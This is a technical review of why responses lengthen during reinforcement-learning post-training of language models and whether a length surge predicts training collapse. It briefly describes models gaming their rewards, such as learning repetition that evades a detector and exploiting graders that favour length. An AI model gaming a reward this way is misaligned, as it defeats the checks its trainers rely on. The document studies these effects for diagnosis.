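Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on the Countdown puzzle, in which the model combines a few given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. Each response earned 0.1 points for correct formatting and another 0.9 for a correct expression. Responses lengthened faster and remained longer when GRPO divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation than when it did not.

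Park and colleagues then repeated the run with the division two more times, with one change each time. One run set every negative advantage to zero, so it learned only from responses that scored above their group's average. The other set every positive advantage to zero. Response length in the positive-only run was similar to that in the run without the division, while length in the negative-only run was similar to that in the original run with the division. They conclude that the negative gradients alone caused the initial growth.

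The scale of the rewards helps to explain why responses grow longer. A weak model solves almost no puzzles at first, so nearly all its responses score either 0 or 0.1. If half of a group scores 0.1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.05, and dividing by it makes every advantage 20 times larger. Park and colleagues suggest that the enlarged negative updates lower the probability of every token in the penalised responses, including the end-of-text token. Once that token is improbable enough, the model keeps writing after giving its answer.

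This kind of growth brings no clear gain in accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 60 per cent average accuracy with the division and 85 per cent without it. A 3-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way (86 and 84 per cent), so the damage may be confined to models that start out weak. A Llama model also produced longer responses with the division, but Park and colleagues did not separate positive from negative updates for that model.

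The experiment identifies a cause of early growth in a small model with a two-part reward and a limit of 1,024 tokens. It does not show whether a sample-level or a token-level loss contributes more to the growth, because Park and colleagues left that setting at their training library's default. The effect should also be smaller with a plain 0/1 reward, because a group with half its responses correct has a standard deviation of 0.5, and dividing by that only doubles the advantages.

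*RL in Name Only?* adds a second comparison on Countdown, also with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training only on correct responses kept length roughly constant. Adding wrong responses with a negative weight made wrong answers on the test problems much longer, as they were under GRPO. The paper attributes this growth to spreading the advantage evenly over the tokens and dividing by length. Its experiments show that wrong answers contribute to the growth, but they do not isolate the effect of dividing by length, because no run removed that step.

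Leaving wrong answers out of training is useful for diagnosis but is often a poor remedy, because the model can end up solving fewer problems. In the same comparison, the model trained only on correct answers solved 54 per cent of the Countdown problems, while the GRPO model solved 71 per cent. With a smaller model of 0.5 billion parameters, training only on correct answers gave the better result, 44 per cent against 38 per cent for GRPO.

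Negative updates do not lengthen responses in every model, either. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained two distilled reasoning models, which already wrote long responses, on only positive or only negative samples. It limited responses to 8,192 tokens during training and tested the models with limits of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME was lower with the 8,192-token limit than with the 32,768-token limit by 16.0 percentage points before training, 3.9 after negative-only training and 1.3 after positive-only training.

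This evidence about length is only indirect, but it suggests that the model's responses were longer after negative-only training than after positive-only training, though shorter than before training. A likely explanation for the shortening is that training counted responses over 8,192 tokens as wrong, so many of the negative updates fell on the longest responses. If a base model's wrong answers are short, its negative updates fall mostly on short responses instead.

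### Why GSPO shortens responses

A loss function can also push length down. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that aims to stabilise mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It replaces the separate importance ratios of the tokens with one ratio for the whole response, their geometric mean:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

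Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the response. Leaving out clipping, the gradient is:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{s_i A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

The factor $1/|y_i|$ makes this a sample-level loss, so correct responses push length down and wrong ones push it up, as in GRPO. Liu and colleagues argue that GSPO's clipping upsets this balance. GSPO clips whole responses, so it excludes many more tokens from the update than GRPO does. They also follow the common practice of setting the upper clipping bound further from 1 than the lower one. With their settings, a wrong response drops out of the update once its ratio falls below 0.998, and a correct one once its ratio rises above 1.0025. More wrong responses than correct ones drop out, so the correct ones have the larger effect on the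 update and length falls.

To test for shortening, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images and text, and changed only the loss. GRPO made the model's responses longer and GSPO made them shorter. They then multiplied each response's term in the GSPO objective by the response's length, which cancels the $1/|y_i|$ factor. The resulting algorithm, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), did not shorten the responses.

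The two text models also wrote longer responses when trained with LUSPO than with GSPO. On validation problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 3,940 tokens with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 11,014 and 6,757. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was also higher with LUSPO, at 14.7 against 11.8 per cent for the 7B model and 83.6 against 76.7 per cent for the 30B model.

LUSPO is good evidence that dividing by length can limit response length, but weaker evidence for the part of the argument about clipping, because it changes the length factor and not the clipping rule. Tang and colleagues provide partial support because their 104-billion-parameter model's responses grew little under GSPO, but they do not report that GSPO made the responses shorter.

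The training data also mattered. With GSPO, responses shrank when Liu and colleagues trained the image model on a broad set of visual reasoning problems, but grew when they added mathematics problems that need longer reasoning. The loss was the same both times, and its effect on length was too weak to outweigh the change in data. Knowing only which loss a run uses is therefore not enough to predict whether its responses will grow or shrink.

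### Checking whether the loss is the cause

The first thing to check is which loss the training code computes, because the algorithm's name is not a reliable guide. PPO as originally formulated does not divide by response length, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source implementations in early 2025, including verl's, and found that all of them did. The loss is sample-level if the line that averages it over tokens divides by the number of tokens in each response. The code will also show whether the advantages are divided by a standard deviation, and whether that deviation is computed over one group or the whole batch.

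The engineer can then use stored rollouts to check whether the loss could plausibly have lengthened responses. For each prompt with both correct and wrong responses, the engineer averages $L$ and $1/L$ separately over the correct and the wrong responses, then enters these averages in the formula for the loss in use. The rollouts should date from before the growth began, because growth changes the averages. If the formula predicts shorter responses but responses are getting longer, the normalisation is probably not the main cause. If it predicts growth, the normalisation is worth investigating further, but the calculation simplifies too much to prove that it is the cause.

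A second way to check the cause is to measure response lengths on a fixed set of prompts, separately for correct and wrong answers. If wrong answers grow while correct ones stay level or shrink, a sample-level loss is a plausible cause. If both grow together, the calculation does not explain the growth under either loss, and the reward or the token limit becomes a more likely cause. Tang and colleagues' experiments with answer formats and token limits, for example, produced this kind of growth.

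Two further measurements help to locate the problem:

- The share of tokens that clipping excludes, counted separately for positive and negative advantages. A large imbalance means that one kind of response dominates the update, as Liu and colleagues suspect in GSPO.
- The probability of the end-of-text token immediately after the final answer, computed on the same stored responses at successive checkpoints. If it falls as length rises, the run shows the pattern that Park and colleagues describe.

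The strongest test is to restart training from a checkpoint saved before the growth began, once with the original loss and once with only the normalisation changed. Both branches should use the same prompts in the same order, and a second pair with a different random seed shows how much the curves vary by chance. If response length grows only in the original branch, the normalisation is a cause. If it grows in both, a third branch can omit the division by the standard deviation, and a fourth can set all negative advantages to zero to test whether the growth depends on wrong answers.

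Changing the normalisation can also scale the gradient by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The Adam optimiser, which most of these runs use, largely cancels a constant factor, but a fixed cap on the gradient norm does not. Choosing $N$ so that both branches start with about the same gradient norm avoids mistaking an effect of the cap for an effect of the loss. An alarm threshold for the gradient norm also does not carry over from a run with one normalisation to a run with the other.

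## Causes of growth in the reward, the stopping rule and the token limit

Responses can also grow because of what the grader rewards, what counts as a finished response, or how many tokens the limit allows. These causes are usually visible in the responses, so it helps to read a few dozen from before and after the growth began.

### Growth that pays

Some problems need long reasoning, and a model that learns to solve them may write more. In the last stage of Ring-Zero, Tang and colleagues trained their trillion-parameter model to answer in three modes, each with its own system prompt and token limit. They then tested the same weights in each mode on AIME problems and on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT):

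| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Going from low to medium raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on both benchmarks. Going from medium to high added 4.3 points on HMMT but only 0.6 on AIME. The value of extra length therefore depends on how hard the problems are and how long the responses already were.

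To find out whether longer responses are helping in a particular run, an engineer needs to measure accuracy and length on a fixed set of prompts, preferably split by difficulty. If they are helping, accuracy should rise with length, and both increases should come mostly from the harder prompts.

Even that pattern can mislead. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key, rewarding only valid formatting and moderate length. Late in training, responses grew by 14.0 per cent while average accuracy improved by 10.5 per cent, and the growth on a fixed benchmark was largest for hard problems. Xin and colleagues interpret this as deeper reasoning. But length was itself part of the reward, so the responses would probably have grown whether or not the extra text helped.

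A stricter test is to cut the later checkpoint's responses at the length that was typical before the growth, prompt the model to answer immediately, and score the answers. If accuracy does not drop, the extra tokens were unnecessary.

Models can also improve while their responses get shorter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems. The model's validation score rose from 0.49 to 0.88 while its median response length fell. Many early responses had run out of tokens before reaching an answer, so part of the improvement may have come from finishing more responses.

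### Text after the answer

Tang and colleagues compared two format rules on their 104-billion-parameter model. The looser rule only required the model to put its reasoning between tags. The stricter rule also required separate tags around the answer, followed by the end-of-text token. Under the looser rule, response length rose rapidly while the reward did not change. Tang and colleagues read the responses and found endless garbled text after the answers. Under the stricter rule, a response earned no reward unless it ended properly, and the rapid growth disappeared.

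A grader that only checks for an answer gives the same reward regardless of what follows it. So when a correct response ends in garbled text, the update reinforces that text along with the solution. The stricter rule removes the reward for such responses. It differed from the looser rule in two ways, but the end-of-text requirement is more likely to have fixed the problem because the model was failing to stop.

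The negative updates that Park and colleagues studied may also cause a model to keep writing after its answer, so readers cannot tell from the text alone whether the loss or the stopping rule is at fault. Appending a thousand random tokens to a correct response and grading it tests the rule directly. If the response still earns full reward, the rule is too loose. Another sign of a loose rule is that some responses marked correct were truncated, because the grader is then accepting responses that never ended.

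### Longer answers to solved problems

Tang and colleagues measured length inertia on a set of solved problems that could change during training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, instead used a fixed set of prompts that the model already solved in every rollout at the start of training. Responses to these prompts still grew longer during training, on both training and test problems.

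This result also counts against Tang and colleagues' explanation that the token-level loss causes the growth, because Wu and colleagues saw the same kind of growth with a sample-level loss. These prompts had no effect on the update as long as the model kept solving them in every rollout, so the growth must have come from training on other prompts.

Wu and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems makes the model more likely to write words such as "wait" and "however" in all its responses, and that each such word tends to start another stretch of reasoning. They counted these words on problems the model always solved and on problems it solved less than 60 per cent of the time. The counts rose on both, and more on the hard ones. This fits the explanation, but longer responses contain more of most common words anyway, so the number of these words per thousand tokens would be better evidence.

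In sampled text, needless growth typically appears as rechecking that never changes the answer. The hesitation words alone do not identify it, because Xin and colleagues saw similar words become more frequent while accuracy improved. Growth on problems that the model could already solve is a better sign.

### Raising the token limit

A higher token limit can lengthen responses too. Tang and colleagues trained their smaller model with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The higher limit nearly doubled the average response length but improved the reward only marginally. They conclude that the model lengthens its responses to fill the available space.

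A simpler explanation is that the 16,000-token limit holds length down by penalising every response that would have exceeded it, and the higher limit relaxes that pressure. Both explanations predict longer responses under the higher limit. The token-level loss also lengthened this model's responses, which makes the cause of the growth even harder to identify.

Other models have gained more from a higher token limit. R1-Zero's performance jumped when its engineers doubled the limit. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters, describes raising the limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in five steps. The final model scored 86.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 86.8 per cent on a set of logic puzzles, compared with 83.3 and 80.1 per cent for the 40,000-token version. However, it had also trained for longer and on harder problems, so the higher limit may not account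 for all of the improvement.

MiniMax's engineers raised the token limit in stages, each time waiting until the 99th percentile of response length approached the current limit and perplexity had settled. But late in training at each limit, the later parts of responses became garbled and perplexity rose. The engineers traced this to wrong responses, which lengthened faster than correct ones and reached the limit first. Nearly every token at the latest positions therefore belongs to a wrong response. Updates there mostly make tokens less probable, and the model has few correct examples from which to learn what to write instead.

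This kind of garbling can begin before a response reaches an answer, whereas Ring-Zero's came after the answer. To stop the garbling, the engineers cut repetitive responses short, combined sample-level and token-level normalisation, and tightened the caps on the gradient and the importance ratio. They do not report testing these changes separately, so it is unclear which ones mattered.

### Rewards that pay for length

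Some rewards pay for length explicitly. Xin and colleagues tested one that adds a bonus proportional to response length:

$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

Here $L$ is the response length, $L_{\max}$ is the token limit of 3,072, and $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Response length rose sharply, and the truncation rate had reached 52.9 per cent by step 54. Accuracy fell sharply because many responses stopped before they reached an answer.

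The length bonus has its strongest effect on prompts the model cannot solve. If four responses to such a prompt are all wrong and have lengths of 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 tokens, a plain 0/1 reward gives each an advantage of zero. With the length bonus, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the update favours the longest wrong answer.

Making the bonus smaller does not solve this. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, derive the advantage for any reward that adds a length score $S$ with weight $\lambda$ to the task reward $R$:

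$$A = \frac{(R-\mu_R)+\lambda(S-\mu_S)}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group averages, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the combined reward. If every response in a group has the same task reward, the first term is zero and $\sigma$ equals $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of $S$. The weight $\lambda$ then cancels, so even a tiny bonus determines the whole advantage.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in length penalties. Responses quickly became shorter and the task reward fell at every weight they tried. They propose multiplying the task reward by the length score instead, so that a wrong answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from its length.

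The incentive close to the token limit matters most, as results with Xin and colleagues' own reward show. The reward's length term rises with response length up to a chosen fraction of the limit and then falls. With the peak at half the limit, truncation stayed low. When they moved the peak to the full limit, responses quickly grew towards that length, much as with the linear bonus.

A reward can also favour length without anyone intending it. MiniMax's engineers used language models to grade open-ended tasks and found that these graders favoured longer responses regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Training the graders on more varied data and adversarial examples often failed to prevent this, so the engineers monitored for it during reinforcement learning and recalibrated the graders when it appeared. A simple check is to plot reward against length among equally correct responses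 and see whether longer ones score higher.

The damage done by a reward that favors longer responses depends partly on the token limit. In the visual reasoning experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, a direct reward for length made responses longer but did not break training. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, the token limit was tight, so the growth led to truncated responses. They do not report whether accuracy would have recovered with more training.

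### Repetition loops

Loops can start as sensible rechecking. In one of Xin and colleagues' samples, the model must find the nonzero number of dogs a company moves between two dog walkers. It wrongly assumes that the ratio of the walkers' pay stays the same and gets zero. After finding that the problem rules this out, it writes that it will solve the equation "step by step again", then repeats the same lines and gets zero again.

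MiniMax's engineers found that complex prompts could produce extremely long, repetitive responses "whose large gradients threatened model stability". Simple text matching missed many of these loops because the repetition varied. But once in a loop, the model gave each next token a very high probability, so the engineers stopped generation after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99. They report that this prevented instability and sped up generation, but they give no gradient norms with and without loops. The rule also needs a generous token limit, because with a limit of 4,000 tokens, most loops would reach it before the rule could stop them.

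Loops could produce large gradients even though each highly predictable token contributes little. At the model's output layer, a token with a probability of 0.99 contributes only about a fiftieth as much as one with a probability of 0.5. But loops contain thousands of tokens, and repeated text pushes the weights in much the same direction each time, while the contributions of more varied text partly cancel out.

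Whether the grader accepts repetitive responses may matter more than their length. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a learned reward model that scored each reasoning step, plus an answer check on a tenth of the problems. Up to step 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but training remained healthy. At step 361, highly repetitive and truncated responses first appeared among those marked correct. Reward and accuracy collapsed at step 365.

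The sequence makes sense because training reinforces the loop when its advantage is positive and discourages it when the advantage is negative. Length gave little warning because it rose sharply only after step 361. Cheng and colleagues also tried giving repetitive "correct" responses zero reward, but this helped little because the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed. The result comes from a single run in which they had doubled the weight of the learned reward, so it may not carry over to ordinary RLVR.

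Other training reports support parts of this account. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) suggests that overlong responses persisted because many were repetitive and the repetition received no negative feedback. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) compares training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a repetition penalty, which was larger the earlier the repetition began. Scores on AIME problems were steadier with the penalty. This is more direct evidence that repetition contributes to instability, although it comes from one model and does not show that gradients are the reason.

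Detecting loops automatically is difficult. *rStar2-Agent* reports that a check for repeated word sequences also flagged careful reasoning. An engineer can read the text and check whether each pass adds anything new, such as a different method or a corrected step. Repetition at the start of training is less worrying. Xin and colleagues' models at first repeated the boxed final answer many times, but this stopped within 15 training steps.

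### Telling the causes apart

More than one cause can operate in the same run. For example, when a loose stopping rule lets the model continue past a correct answer, the grader can reward a response that ends in a loop.

| Cause | Accompanying signs | Does it threaten stability by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems need longer reasoning | Accuracy rises with length on fixed prompts, mostly hard ones; the extra text adds new steps | Probably not, unless many responses reach the token limit |
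| Loose stopping rule | Text continues after the answer; reward stays flat; some truncated responses count as correct | Not in Ring-Zero's test, where reward stalled but did not fall; riskier if the extra text becomes a loop |
| Needless reasoning | Responses to already solved prompts lengthen; rechecking does not change the answer | No direct evidence that it does; the clear cost is compute |
| Higher token limit | Growth follows a change of limit; wrong responses reach the new limit first | Sometimes; MiniMax's engineers saw later text become garbled |
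| Reward that pays for length | Longer responses score higher at equal correctness; truncation climbs | It can badly reduce accuracy under a tight limit; lasting collapse is unproven |
| Loops in responses marked wrong | The same lines recur; token probabilities stay near 1 | Disputed; MiniMax's engineers saw a threat, but Cheng and colleagues' run tolerated repetitive wrong answers for 360 steps |
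| Loops in responses marked correct | Repetition and truncation appear among rewarded responses | Probably yes; one run collapsed within five updates |

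## Evidence that a length surge comes before collapse

The most direct evidence on timing comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems and saw training collapse. Looking back through the training metrics, they noticed that average response length had tripled long before accuracy fell.

### How the models were trained

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on a filtered version of DAPO's dataset with about 13,000 problems. Each step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 1,024 responses, so one pass through the data took 204 steps. The token limit was 8,192 and the learning rate was constant at 10⁻⁶. Training used no KL penalty and excluded groups in which the responses were all correct or all incorrect.

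Training was fully on-policy because the optimiser made only one update per batch of rollouts. It always updated the same weights that had generated the text, which rules out stale rollouts as a cause of the collapse. The only remaining gap was training-inference mismatch between the generation software (vLLM) and the training software (FSDP).

The advantage was each response's reward minus the average reward of the other 15, with no division by a standard deviation. The surge therefore cannot come from the enlarged negative updates that lengthened responses in Park and colleagues' Countdown experiment. But the paper does not specify whether the loss was sample-level or token-level, so that choice may still have contributed.

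### The order of events

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Average length rises from about 1,000 to 3,000–4,000 tokens | Near step 110 | Near step 90 |
| Mismatch starts to rise sharply | About step 300 | No step given |
| Validation accuracy collapses | About step 300 | No step given |
| Lead time | About 190 steps | Unknown |

In the 4B run, the surge came about 190 steps before the collapse, or nearly a full pass through the data. The mismatch was not an early warning, because it rose as accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues also show a rising gradient norm with a marker at step 300, but they do not say when the rise began. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, they wrote that the gradient norm grew as the mismatch widened. By their account, length increased first, and the mismatch and gradient norm changed at roughly the same time as accuracy. The gradient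 curve is smoothed, so it does not reliably show whether the gradient norm rose a few steps before accuracy fell.

The duration of the lead time is less certain than its existence. The first version puts the drop in accuracy and the jump in mismatch at 350 to 400 steps, which would make the lead time 240 to 290 steps. Neither version explains the difference, which could come from a different run or a different reading of the same curve.

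Some of that time may not be usable. Making the first learning rate cut at step 125 or 204 prevented the collapse, but making it at step 250 only postponed it. The schedule that started at step 250 also spaced its later cuts further apart, so the late start may not fully explain the difference. Still, an engineer who waits for accuracy to fall before cutting the learning rate may act too late to prevent a collapse.

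The paper reports neither the median length nor the truncation rate, so truncated responses could account for much of the surge. If 28 to 42 per cent of responses had reached the 8,192-token limit and the rest had stayed at 1,000 tokens, the average would have been 3,000 to 4,000 tokens.

### Training on less data

Two further runs used subsets of the dataset, one with 25 per cent of the problems (roughly 3,250) and the other with 2.5 per cent (roughly 325). At 64 problems per step, 300 steps amount to about 1.5 passes through the full dataset, 6 through the larger subset and 59 through the smaller.

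Repeating the same problems does not seem to have caused the collapse, since smaller datasets did not bring it forward. The run on a quarter of the data collapsed slightly later than the run on all of it, and the run on 2.5 per cent was still improving after 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of passes through the data is a poor guide to when a run will fail, which seems right, at least for this setup. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports related evidence from mixture-of-experts models, where neither changing the training batches nor restarting from an earlier checkpoint prevented collapse.

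These runs could also have tested the length signal, but the paper does not report their response lengths. The case for a link between the surge and collapse would be stronger if the surge had come later in the run that collapsed later. If it had stayed near step 110 in all three runs, including the one still improving at step 300, it would look more like an ordinary early phase of training.

### Training with a lower learning rate

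Another run used the same software and number format but a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the original, and the mismatch stayed low. The mismatch therefore depends on how training has changed the weights, and is not a fixed amount of rounding error that the two programs always produce. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large updates eventually move the weights into regions where small numerical errors grow, but they did not test this.

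When the learning rate was cut tenfold, the run had its own sudden surge at around step 1,500. The paper argues that the cut therefore did not simply slow everything down tenfold, which would have stretched the original curve and moved the collapse from step 300 to about step 3,000.

This experiment is good evidence that the size of the updates affects the mismatch, but it provides little evidence about response length, which the paper again does not report for this run. A lower learning rate probably slows length growth as well. If responses reached 3,500 tokens without a collapse, long responses alone are not enough to cause one. If they stayed near 1,000 tokens, the lower rate may have worked partly by preventing the surge.

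The meaning of a growing gradient norm is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues reason that the true gradient should shrink as the model learns its training problems, so a growing norm must mean that noise is taking over, but they did not measure signal and noise separately. They also count both random variation and systematic bias as noise, and these may have different effects. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* reports that multiplying each token's weight in the loss by a random number averaging 1 did not make the mismatch grow abnormally, whereas raising the weight of improbable tokens by 20 per cent, a systematic change, did. The experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, but it suggests that a larger gradient norm alone does not identify which part of the error is harmful.

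### Whether length inflates the mismatch measure

The paper's measure of mismatch compares the log-probabilities that the two programs assign to each response. As printed, it is equivalent to:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} d_{i,t}\right|, \qquad d_{i,t} = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_{i,t}) - \log \pi_{\text{gen}}(y_{i,t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ are the probabilities from the training and generation software. The inner sum has one term per token, so longer responses would give a larger $M$ even if the per-token differences between the two programs did not grow. An increase from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens would multiply $M$ by 3.5 if all the differences had the same sign and size, and by about 1.9 if they were independent and averaged zero. Length alone would therefore account for part of a rise in mismatch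 after a length surge.

The experiments almost certainly used an average rather than a sum. They ran on the training library verl, whose source code (verl, 2025) computes a metric with the same name, `log_ppl_abs_diff`, by averaging over the tokens of each response before taking the absolute value. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), part of the library's documentation, also defines perplexity with a mean over tokens, and Li is the corresponding author of the Qwen3 study. The timing also supports an average, because a summed measure should have jumped with the length surge near step 110, but the reported jump came near step 300.

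An average has the opposite weakness: it can understate the mismatch in long responses. The metric averages the differences within a response before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative differences cancel, and they cancel more completely in long responses. If the differences were independent and averaged zero, lengthening responses from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens would lower the metric by about 47 per cent. The typical difference per token could then nearly double before the metric returned to its pre-surge level. Some of the 190 steps between the surge and the rise in mismatch could therefore be a delay in the measurement.

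An engineer can check for this with a measure that does not cancel. The code in verl also logs `k3_kl`, which averages the following quantity over all tokens:

$$k_3 = r - 1 - \log r, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}}$$

This is zero when the programs agree about a token and positive when they disagree. The largest difference in each batch is also worth recording. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes Qwen3-1.7B runs in which the average difference per token was small, but some tokens had log-probabilities that differed by nearly 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means that one program assigns the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

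### What the two models can establish

The study gives the time between a length surge and collapse in only one case. Both models come from the same family and were trained on the same problems with the same software, and the paper does not mention repeat runs with different random seeds. Several other 4B runs also collapsed, including one that used the FP16 number format instead of BF16, but they share most of their setup with the baseline, and the paper does not show separate length curves for them.

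Zhang and colleagues also picked response length after examining "various RL training metrics", which they do not list. Among a dozen curves from a failed run, one will often have moved shortly before the failure by chance. The 8B model partly addresses this concern, because both its surge and the best time to start lowering its learning rate came earlier. But the paper gives no collapse time for that model, so the 8B result cannot confirm how far ahead of collapse the surge comes.

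The paper also doesn't define a surge. It describes average length tripling "in just a few steps" but gives no minimum increase, time window or smoothing rule. The length growth in both runs would count as a surge under almost any definition. Growth from 1,000 to 2,500 tokens over 150 steps might not, and the study doesn't show whether a run with such growth is at risk of collapse.

Nobody counted the surges that did not lead to a collapse, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Base models often start with short answers and write longer ones as they learn to reason, so many healthy runs may have a surge in their first few hundred steps. Suppose 30 per cent of runs collapse and 95 per cent of those have a surge first. If 80 per cent of stable runs also have one, seeing a surge raises the probability of collapse only from 30 to 34 per cent. If 20 per cent of stable runs have one, it raises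 the probability to 67 per cent. We cannot tell from the Qwen3 study which case is closer to the truth.

The study may even contain a counterexample. One 4B run kept the learning rate constant but did not collapse. It used truncated importance sampling, which corrects for the mismatch by weighting each token by its importance ratio, capped at 2 in this run. If its responses also tripled in length, then a surge need not lead to collapse when something else limits the effects of the mismatch. The paper does not report this run's length curve, which would be among the most informative in the study.

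The experimenters also never did a run that held response length down and left everything else alone. They could have penalised long responses or lowered the token limit before step 110. If the collapse had then disappeared, that would have been evidence that length contributes to it, although either change also alters what the model learns. If the collapse had still come at step 300, the surge would be at most a sign of some other change. It could still serve as a warning, but shortening responses would not prevent the collapse. The paper gives a theoretical reason to suspect length, because its bound on the gradient error grows with the square of response length, but a bound only limits how large the error could be.

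### Later studies of similar collapses

Later work has reproduced collapse in these two models, but not the finding about length. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and two other Qwen-family models on a different set of mathematics problems. With the default software, all four models improved and then lost accuracy. The paper cites the Qwen3 study among the existing remedies for mismatch, but its own remedy involves neither response length nor the learning rate.

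Ke and colleagues noticed that the generation software kept some intermediate results at 32-bit precision, while the training software rounded them to 16 bits. They changed the training software to round in the same places as the generation software. This prevented the collapse in all four models, even when the researchers changed only the part of the network that encodes token positions. In a separate test on fixed responses from the 8B model, that change reduced the estimated mismatch by only 8.9 per cent. A modest numerical change can therefore keep these models stable without directly controlling response length.

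These experiments would test the length signal well, because each model has a run that collapsed and several that did not, all with the same learning objective. The main results cover accuracy and mismatch but not response length. If the stable runs had surges as large as the collapsing ones, a surge would be a normal part of training these models and a poor warning of collapse. The signal would have passed a much harder test than the original study's if only the collapsing runs had surges.

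There is stronger evidence that mismatch is a cause and not just another symptom. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes generation software that gives exactly the same token probabilities as the training software. In one comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the run with ordinary generation software started to deteriorate after step 280, and its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run without mismatch reached 0.534. The paper also reports stable training without mismatch on Qwen3-1.7B across three random seeds. Its training metrics do not include response length, so it is unknown whether a surge came before the failures.

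Length growth may also give a different amount of warning in mixture-of-experts models. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, mismatch rose by 88 per cent in a mixture-of-experts model but by only 2 per cent over the same stretch of training in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The models and training data differed, so architecture may not explain the whole gap. But both models in the Qwen3 length study were dense, so a lead time of 190 steps may be too optimistic for models whose mismatch grows this much faster.

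A shared rule for dating collapses would make such comparisons easier. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) date a collapse to a given step if the reward falls, within the next 50 updates, below half its value at that step and then stays there for at least 10 updates in a row. A rule like this could settle whether the Qwen3-4B-Base run failed at step 300 or closer to 400, but it misses slow failures. In one GRPO run from the zero-mismatch study, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over some 650 steps, which was probably too gradual to count.

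YSS and colleagues used this rule on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B and found that entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed. On one mathematics dataset, the Qwen model collapsed at around update 200. With four updates per batch of rollouts, that was only about 50 batches into training, compared with about 300 in the on-policy run. The collapses may also have been of different kinds. Zhang and colleagues report that lowering the learning rate kept entropy higher than in their baseline, which suggests that entropy had dropped in the failing run. If the collapses did differ, a length surge may come before one kind but not the other.

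Length can also fall before accuracy does. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run that trained on a single harmful example. Average response length dropped from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 in 58 steps, mostly within the first 20, as the model began giving answers without working. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark then fell from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent. The paper recommends monitoring length as a sign of collapse, but an alarm triggered only by growth would not have detected this collapse.

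## How longer responses could destabilise training

The generation software and the training software assign slightly different probabilities to each token, and these differences can add up more over a longer response. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting gradient error, and this limit grows with the square of response length. Their proof is the main theoretical reason to think that a length surge helps cause a collapse rather than just preceding it.

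### A quadratic limit on the gradient error

The proof compares two gradients. The ideal gradient averages over responses sampled with the training software's probabilities. The actual gradient averages over responses from the generation software, although the training software still computes the derivatives. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the proof makes two assumptions:

- After any prompt and preceding text, the two programs' probabilities for the next token differ by at most $\Delta$ in total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over the vocabulary.
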